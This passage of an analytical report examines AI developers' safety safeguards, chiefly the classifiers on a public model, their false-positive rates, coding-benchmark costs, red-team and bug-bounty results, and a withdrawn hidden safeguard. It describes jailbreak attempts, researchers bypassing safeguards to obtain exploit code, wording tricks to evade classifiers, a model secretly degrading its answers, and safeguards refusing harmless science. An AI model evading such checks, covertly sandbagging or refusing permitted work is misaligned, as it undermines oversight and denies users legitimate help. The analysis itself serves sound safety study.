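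The probe study by Kramár and colleagues is better evidence on Google's safeguards because it counted false positives directly. It did not measure how much the safeguards reduce the work a Gemini user gets done. Google could now measure this by giving Argon the same coding tasks with and without guardrails, since it already provides both versions.

### Late and thin reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break safety promises the company had made to the US government and international bodies. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week after first saying this the company had still published nothing. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental".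 This is a weak excuse, because anyone could use the model free of charge and the label does nothing to limit misuse.

The first card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available. The public was therefore using the model that set off the cyber alert for at least three weeks before Google published any safety results. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also been late that year with a system card for its Deep Research tool.

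Google's reporting improved with Gemini 3 Pro, for which it published safety results at launch. Mowshowitz welcomed this in a review on his blog, thezvi, but was disappointed that Google did not name the outside testers, who could have confirmed or disputed its account. Google said it chose testers for their expertise and that they used their own methods, but readers can't judge either claim without knowing who the testers were.

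The safety documentation for Gemini 4 is mixed. Argon has by far the longest safety report of any model in the series, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, whose newest entry is dated 5 November 2026, has no card for Carbon.

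## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model tested with and without safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that keep users from its strongest abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, available to a small group of vetted partners, lacks some of those safeguards. Both use the same weights. Anthropic published several coding scores for each version, a comparison still missing for OpenAI's and Google's models.

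### From a restricted preview to a public release

Anthropic offered the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders of critical software early access to its newest model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic planned to let software makers test their products before attackers had a similar tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

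The restriction had some support outside Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. But no written rule required the restriction, and Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from its RSP, which has no cyber threshold.

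Before the June release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that general access would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Making them both strong and precise was difficult because attackers and defenders ask for much of the same help. Yet Anthropic released the public version nine weeks after the preview.

Anthropic temporarily accepted less precise safeguards. At launch, it told users that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It wrote in the system card for the two models that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, acknowledged that the safeguards could send some legitimate scientific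 and security work to a weaker model. The company also had a commercial reason to hurry, since Fable 5 costs twice as much to use as its Opus models.

### Below CB-2, by a narrow margin

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, meaning one that can help people with basic training make known weapons. This is largely because Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for several weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to treat this one differently. The automated tests did not provide that evidence. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a virology test on which experts average 22%, and 77% and 91% on the two long virology tasks that Anthropic had also given Opus 4. The 77% was slightly below Mythos Preview's score, apparently because Mythos 5 writes shorter answers and skips small steps that earn points.

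Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, the tier for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six PhD biologists each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

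Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five if all the teams were equally good (3 of the 15 possible pairs). Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. The estimate of working days is the graders' guess, with no control group to check it against.

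In another test, Mythos 5 had to predict whether modified versions of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies would assemble correctly. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's launch post highlights that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this task by reasoning alone. The system card adds that every Claude model from the much weaker Sonnet 4.6 onward did so too, which makes the result less striking. Mythos 5 did show better judgement than the other Claude models. When testers supplied potentially misleading training data from a related virus, the others did worse, while Mythos 5's performance held steady.

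Experts found that Mythos 5 rarely came up with new approaches and tended to over-engineer its designs. It often identified a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway. In a trial where five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, every plan still had critical gaps. Nobody tested the model's designs in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether they would have worked.

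Anthropic still expects the model to speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds close to a dangerous threshold, which Anthropic had recently reworded. In April, it defined CB-2 as the ability to significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By June, CB-2 required the ability to stand in for a world-leading specialist. A model that materially raises an expert team's chances seems to fit April's ability requirement better than June's, though the April definition also required weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. A rating of "below CB-2" was therefore less reassuring in June than it would have been in April.

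Anthropic judged the model to be just below the CB-2 threshold but, as a precaution, gave it the kind of wider safeguards that the company's framework sets for that level. In April, Anthropic had written that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. In June, it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, and it extended the safeguards to most of biology and chemistry.

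### The lower cyber tier covers a wide range

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower of two cyber tiers in its separate compliance framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but still depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to resistance.

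The UK AI Security Institute's tests support that placement. Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. No model has completed the attack on a version of that network with basic defences, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. It also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute concluded that the model can attack small, poorly secured networks once it is inside them. The simulations had no human defenders, so a real company might resist better.

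Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before Fable 5, had no safeguards as broad as Fable's. The company's own tests, with Mythos 5's safeguards switched off, show how much the two models differ:

| Cyber test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Open-source programs crashed by a flaw the model found (OSS-Fuzz) | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
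| Stages of an attack on a browser engine completed (ExploitBench) | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Attempts that produced a working exploit in a test version of Firefox's engine | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 turned flaws into working attacks ten times as often in the Firefox test. That test left out some of the browser's defences, so Mythos 5's 88.4% success rate doesn't mean it can break into an ordinary user's browser that easily.

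The same tier can include a model that succeeds 9% of the time and one that succeeds 88% of the time, so it can't determine which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic decided that separately, adding protection because it judged the performance strong enough to justify it. The decision was reasonable, since many criminals could profit from such exploits without a model that runs a whole operation alone. But it rested on the company's judgement rather than a rule, so users and regulators can't use the tiers to predict what Anthropic will do with its next model.

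### What happens to a flagged request

The cyber safeguard follows the design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe screens all traffic and a separate language model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, variations on them that resemble the jailbreaks it most fears, and attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these would allow large-scale abuse. The safeguard is also meant to trigger on dual-use work, such as a security specialist testing a client's defences. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for such work, through a verification programme.

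The biology and chemistry safeguard is broader still. Anthropic says that Fable 5 passes "most requests" on these subjects, including many about harmless science, to Opus 4.8. The older, narrower classifiers against biological and chemical weapons remain in place and block requests outright. A third new safeguard targets distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. A fourth, against the development of rival frontier models, caused a dispute after launch.

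What happens when a safeguard flags a request depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. In the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns the category of reason for the block. Developers can write their own fallback or switch on Anthropic's. A false positive is therefore a mild loss for an app user, but it can make a task fail in software that has no fallback.

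Vetted users get versions with fewer safeguards. Project Glasswing partners have Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic also planned a programme for a small number of biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A researcher who writes software to analyse viral genomes could pass the vetting for biology and still trigger the cyber classifier.

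Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. The data helps the company detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. For a hospital or a law firm, this data retention may matter more than an occasional weaker answer, but no benchmark measures it.

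### Coding scores with the safeguards on and off

Four of the 26 rows in the system card's main results table give scores for both versions of the model. In all four, Fable 5 ran with its real safeguards, including fallback to Opus 4.8.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable. SWE-bench Pro contains harder problems that require larger changes across several files. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model attempts 89 tasks by typing commands, and in OSWorld-Verified, it operates ordinary desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard.

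| Benchmark | Mythos 5 (safeguards off) | Fable 5 (safeguards on) | Opus 4.8 | Points lost | Share of the lead over Opus 4.8 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0% |

The safeguards caused almost no loss in performance that these tests can detect on ordinary programming. The 0.5-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is about 12 of 2,500 attempts, which is no more than two runs of the same model might differ. Results on Toolathlon, a test of 108 office and data tasks, show how large that variation can be. Both versions completed 61.7% of attempts, but Mythos 5 solved more of the tasks on all three tries (58.3% to 55.6%), while Fable 5 solved more of them at least once (68.5% to 66.7%).

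Terminal-Bench is different. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93 of 445, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each. If the other trials were unaffected, the average loss on the interrupted ones was

3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points

Those 18 points are more than three times the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark. The safeguards may have interrupted mainly the tasks on which Mythos 5 is furthest ahead, possibly because those tasks resemble security work. Switching models may also lower the score, since Opus 4.8 has to continue work that another model started. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks triggered the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes, or how many flags were mistakes and how many fell on dual-use work that Anthropic meant to block.

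The loss could also be partly luck. If all 445 trials for each model were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) ≈ 2.3 points

The loss of 3.7 points is about 1.6 times that, a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This is only a rough guide, because the trials are not independent. Both versions attempted the same 89 tasks, and five attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. There is good reason to expect some loss, because a weaker model finished a fifth of the trials, but its size is much less certain.

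Developers who use the API without fallback would probably get worse results. If Mythos 5 would have solved 88% of the interrupted trials, its average on the whole benchmark, and every blocked trial counted as a failure, the score would drop by 0.209 × 88 ≈ 18 points, to about 70%, well below Opus 4.8. A developer could then pay twice as much for a newer model and get fewer of these tasks done. Fallback reduced the loss to 3.7 points, which makes it one of the most valuable parts of the design for users.

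A fifth of trials is also far more than Anthropic expected in daily use, where it said the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. A benchmark of command-line tasks may contain more work that looks like hacking than most people's sessions do. The four results therefore can't be averaged into a single estimate of how much the safeguards reduce helpfulness for programmers. Someone who fixes bugs in a web application should expect something like the SWE-bench result, while someone who administers servers may see something closer to the Terminal-Bench result.

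Whether these losses are acceptable depends partly on what people could use instead. Anthropic was not offering the public Mythos 5 without safeguards, so for most people the alternative was Opus 4.8. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on three of the four benchmarks by nearly as much as Mythos 5 did. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test built from real changes to open-source software, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. Programmers gained a good deal from the release even with conservative safeguards, but little for work that triggers those safeguards.

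### Costs missing from the table

Some of the tests most likely to show a loss are missing from the comparison. One is ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from only its compiled version and documentation. Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden checks, and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 because its cyber classifiers block this kind of task altogether. Rebuilding an old program whose source code has been lost is legitimate work, but malware analysts and software pirates use the same skills.

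In biology, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on FigQA, a test of reading figures from scientific papers, and attributes this to classifiers that flagged biology-related images. Mythos 5 scored 88.9% without tools, but Anthropic doesn't give Fable 5's score. Reading published figures is among the most harmless tasks in biology, so this is clear evidence of false positives, though their number is unknown. The published results on biological data analysis and laboratory protocols also all come from Mythos 5. If most of those questions fall back to Opus 4.8, a biologist who pays for Fable 5 would get roughly Opus 4.8's scores. On the analysis problems that human experts had failed to solve, that would mean 40.0% instead of 46.1%.

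A conventional over-refusal test did not detect these losses in helpfulness. Anthropic gave both versions harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%, a difference within the margin of error. One explanation is that fallback still produces an answer, so a test that counts refusals records a success. The prompts also include subjects such as violence and self-harm, which the new classifiers mostly don't cover. A company could therefore truthfully report almost no over-refusal while its safeguards sent a fifth of a programmer's tasks to a weaker model.

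### What the safeguards stopped

The losses should be weighed against how well the safeguards caught dangerous use. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 without safeguards used more than half of the flaws to gain full control of the engine. With Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes (99.3%).

They did so after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. The safeguards can therefore let a model do some work on a long task before they act, and how much that helps an attacker depends on what those early turns produce. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress in a version of its cyber tests that blocked flagged responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. No one tried to evade the safeguards in either case, so these results show only that they recognise openly offensive work.

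In the apps, a flagged attacker still gets help from Opus 4.8, which completed about 40% of the stages in ExploitBench when tested without safeguards. The design therefore removes only the danger the new model adds to what Anthropic had already accepted with Opus 4.8. The classifiers triggered on every cyber test of Fable 5, so Anthropic concluded that it offers no uplift over Opus 4.8 and published no separate cyber scores for it.

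In a smaller, broader test of misuse, an AI investigator tried about 440 times to get Fable 5 to cooperate with harmful requests. The safeguards switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversations. Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6.

### How hard the safeguards were to break

Anthropic did not expect its cyber safeguards to be perfect. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Several groups tested them before the launch:

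| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of a longer task |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two successes on simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
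| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One realistic task and some simpler ones, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No successes |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison between models because it used the same method on each. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their usual cyber safeguards. A drop from 57% to 5% is too large to dismiss, even though the tasks were mostly simple and Anthropic built both the attacker and the defence.

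The bug bounties are weaker evidence than they sound. Anthropic's launch post says they produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but most of those hours went into attacks on Opus 4.8, whose safeguards used the same classifier but a different probe. Participants also had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. For the private bounty on Fable 5 itself, a run of 2,000 failures is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15% (3 / 2,000) if the attempts are independent. At that rate, an attacker who can try thousands of times may eventually succeed, unless the company notices and closes the account.

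One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and found that Fable 5 complied with no single harmful questions. Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further, obtaining answers to such questions within a few hours. With about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably complete one. The difference suggests that tests with known jailbreaks are a poor guide to what skilled people can devise.

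The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and was working on changes that might let its method complete longer tasks. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it had taken was not a way to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic launched knowing that experts had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. It argued that nobody can prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before people use them on a large scale. That aim is defensible, and the 30 days of stored traffic should help with detection. But it made the safety of the release depend on how quickly the company would respond after launch, which no test before launch could measure.

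All the robustness tests in the table concern cyberattacks. The system card contains no comparable results for the new biology and chemistry classifiers, although these affect more of their users' work and guard against the more catastrophic danger. Anthropic also acknowledges that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. The well-resourced teams that CB-2 concerns are among the attackers most able to attempt such a theft, and Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security against them.

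## Fable 5 after launch: false positives, a hidden safeguard and a suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. In those three weeks, outside testers measured how often its safeguards interrupted harmless work, and Anthropic gave up a safeguard that users could not see. The US government then barred the company from offering the model to foreigners. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier that Anthropic admitted would flag ordinary programming more often.

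### Sessions, tasks and questions

Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that tested the model before its release, found that Claude Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. The rate was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the firm's test of factual knowledge.

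These figures are compatible because they count different units, sessions and benchmark tasks. A session may contain one question or several hundred, and it counts once however many flags it contains, while a benchmark task is often a single question. Artificial Analysis's index also has a far larger share of science questions than most people's work does, and those questions accounted for most of the fallbacks it recorded. It recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of professional work.

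Some testers found much higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions from the evaluation company Vals AI. If it did the same in the Intelligence Index, the 8% would mostly reflect the share of tasks on those subjects.

Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. The difference is the 37.6% of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them, so the safeguards interrupted at least that share of the test.

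An independent tester, seconds0, got a similar result in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points). The tester warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time.

| Tester | What the rate covers | Fallback or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Professional tasks | 2% |
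| Anthropic | Customers' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index tasks | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| seconds0 | Harmless academic questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Graduate-level science questions | At least 37.6% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

A biologist and a web designer could therefore have completely different experiences, even if both read Anthropic's 5% figure correctly. The average helps predict how many customers will complain, but it is little help in predicting an individual user's experience.

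### Why long sessions are more exposed

If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of exchanges, and flags are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a session of *n* exchanges is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Those classifiers covered fewer subjects than Fable 5's, so the last column below shows a rate ten times as high, 0.5%.

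| Exchanges in the session | Chance of a false flag at 0.05% per exchange | At 0.5% per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 63.3% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 99.3% |

About 5% of sessions would contain a false flag if every session had 100 exchanges and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of them, or if every session had 10 exchanges and it wrongly flagged 0.5%. At the higher rate, a programmer whose session ran to 200 exchanges would have a 63% chance of an interruption. Anthropic gave no session lengths with its figure, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the developer blog cozypet, makes the same objection and adds that Anthropic advertises Fable 5 for the long jobs that are most likely to be interrupted.

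The 9.5% estimate assumes that false flags occur independently, which is probably a poor assumption. Suppose that 1% of sessions involve sensitive code and receive all the false flags. An average rate of 0.05% per exchange would then mean a rate of 5% in those sessions. Almost all of them would have a false flag within 200 exchanges, which would make the model nearly unusable for those users, but only about 1% of all sessions would be affected, instead of 9.5%.

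Anthropic warns in a later help page that the safeguards may trigger again if a user switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. It suggests editing the message before trying again.

According to the same page, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one flag can affect many answers. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, sessions lasted 200 exchanges and users never switched back, Opus would handle about 5% of all exchanges, roughly 100 times the share that the classifier flagged.

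Refusals can go undetected in software that uses the API. According to cozypet, the API returns a refusal as a successful response and records the refusal in a separate field. A program that checks only for errors may carry on as if the model had done the work. Developers who know about this can prevent it by checking that field or turning on fallback.

### What the complaints can show

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when he had typed only "hello!" (The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*). The greeting alone is very unlikely to have been the cause, because most users would then have had the same problem. Something else Claude Code sent with the message may have triggered the classifier. The headline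 wrongly combines Famulare's report with Anthropic's average for all users, which can be below 5% even if the rate for one disease researcher is near 100%.

AI safety researchers described changing their language to avoid the classifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes one, who studied the inner workings of models, as saying that Fable 5 helped as long as requests kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". Another had removed all mentions of red-teaming and adversaries from a project. Mowshowitz thought they were mostly joking or guessing. If such tricks do work, honest researchers lose time on them, and attackers can use them just as easily.

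Even people who liked the model agreed that the safeguards were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Mowshowitz described the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comically broad, though his own work had set off the classifiers only once, when he asked Fable 5 about its system card.

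Like the complaints about Codex, these reports show that a kind of error occurs but not how often, and people share the most absurd refusals most widely. Readers also rarely see the whole conversation, so they can't always tell whether a flag was mistaken. The benchmarks are better evidence of how common these errors are, at least for science questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier to allow more harmless requests.

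### Is Opus 4.8 the fair comparison?

Mowshowitz argued that critics were comparing Fable 5 with a product they could never have bought. "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos," he wrote. "The alternative is Opus." On this view, users who get Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases should compare that with getting it in 100% of cases, as they would have if Anthropic had not released Fable 5.

The evidence mostly supports him. With fallback on, Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, even though Opus answered 9% of the questions in its place. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance-style jobs, to a professional standard. Opus 4.8, the next-best model, scored about half that.

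Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with software tools, reported that the safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When Opus took over partway through, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined product passed 22.0% overall, more than Opus alone. However, a 35% share of interrupted tasks would give 21.0% (0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6), so the published figures may not all cover the same tasks.

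The argument is weaker for API users without fallback. Let *F* be Fable 5's success rate when nothing interrupts it, *O* the success rate of Opus 4.8, and *b* the share of tasks that the safeguards block. If blocked tasks are as hard as the others and count as failures, Fable 5 is better only when

(1 − *b*) × *F* > *O*, or *b* < (*F* − *O*) / *F*

If *F* is Mythos 5's score on each benchmark, the break-even point is 13.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro and 6.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the safeguards interrupted about a fifth of trials.

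Fable 5 has other disadvantages that benchmark scores don't measure. It costs more than Opus 4.8 and, Mowshowitz notes, is slower. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because the 30-day data retention would have meant handing over its private questions. Fable 5 was never an alternative to Opus for organisations that can't accept this retention.

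Besides Opus 4.8, customers can choose models from other companies. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks, slightly more than Fable 5 with its fallback. For a customer choosing between companies, the relevant comparison is between the finished products, so the performance Fable 5 loses to its safeguards is a competitive disadvantage even if Fable 5 always beats Opus.

Mowshowitz's comparison is the right one for a person deciding whether to use Fable 5. It doesn't establish that Anthropic set the safeguards well, because a release can leave everyone better off than before and still block far more than it needs to. The comparison with Mythos 5, together with evidence on how many attacks a narrower classifier would miss, is more informative about the safeguards. Mowshowitz accepted part of this point, since he wanted Anthropic to reduce the interruptions to 1% and then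 to 0.1%.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

To choose between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, users also need to know which model is answering and whether it is performing at full capability. One of Fable 5's original safeguards hid this from them.

The safeguard covered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems for pretraining, distributing training over many computers or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worried that its model would speed up other developers whose systems pose similar dangers but may lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it was most worried about were also the most likely to ignore the ban.

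When this safeguard triggered, Fable 5 still answered, but the safeguard was designed to make the answer worse. Unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, it did not switch models or notify the user, which made it a form of tar pitting in a commercial product. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch, listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

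Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, it would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). The share would be lower if they sent much more traffic than average.

Anthropic had a practical reason for secrecy. When a fallback is visible, attackers know immediately whether a request has triggered the classifier and can reword it until it passes. The classifier then has to cover a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers must work out whether a mediocre answer is sabotage or an ordinary mistake. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison,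 2026), Anthropic said this had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives".

Researchers reacted angrily within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared harm to academic research.

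Howard's objection applies to any restriction on AI research, visible or not. So does the complaint from Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, that the model would give weaker help with the AI part of work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said it was targeting only frontier development, so most medical research should have been unaffected, but outsiders had no way to check. The secrecy created a separate risk that a scientist who received a weakened answer would blame a sound idea for the poor result and abandon it.

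Mowshowitz thought some critics overreacted, because every AI company already shapes its models' answers in ways users can't see. He still considered the policy unacceptable. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of requests but made people suspicious of 3% of them, he argued, the suspicion would do more damage than openly downgrading ten times as many requests. His numbers are hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound, because users who see a fallback can rephrase the request, appeal or turn to another model, while those who only suspect one can do little except trust the product less.

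Anthropic reversed its decision almost immediately. Goldman reported the reversal on 10 June, and the company revised the system card on 11 June. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. It also admitted that the visible safeguard would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers, but did not estimate how many. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

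The reversal makes false positives easier to count. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% estimate while the safeguard was hidden, and benchmark scores for AI research tasks would have been hard to interpret. A company that judged safeguards only by their number of false positives would have preferred the hidden design, so that number is an incomplete measure of a safeguard's drawbacks.

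### The suspension

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to the models, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). American customers lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

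The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass. The company tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the examples in the report, so it does not show what the same method could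 have achieved on harder targets.

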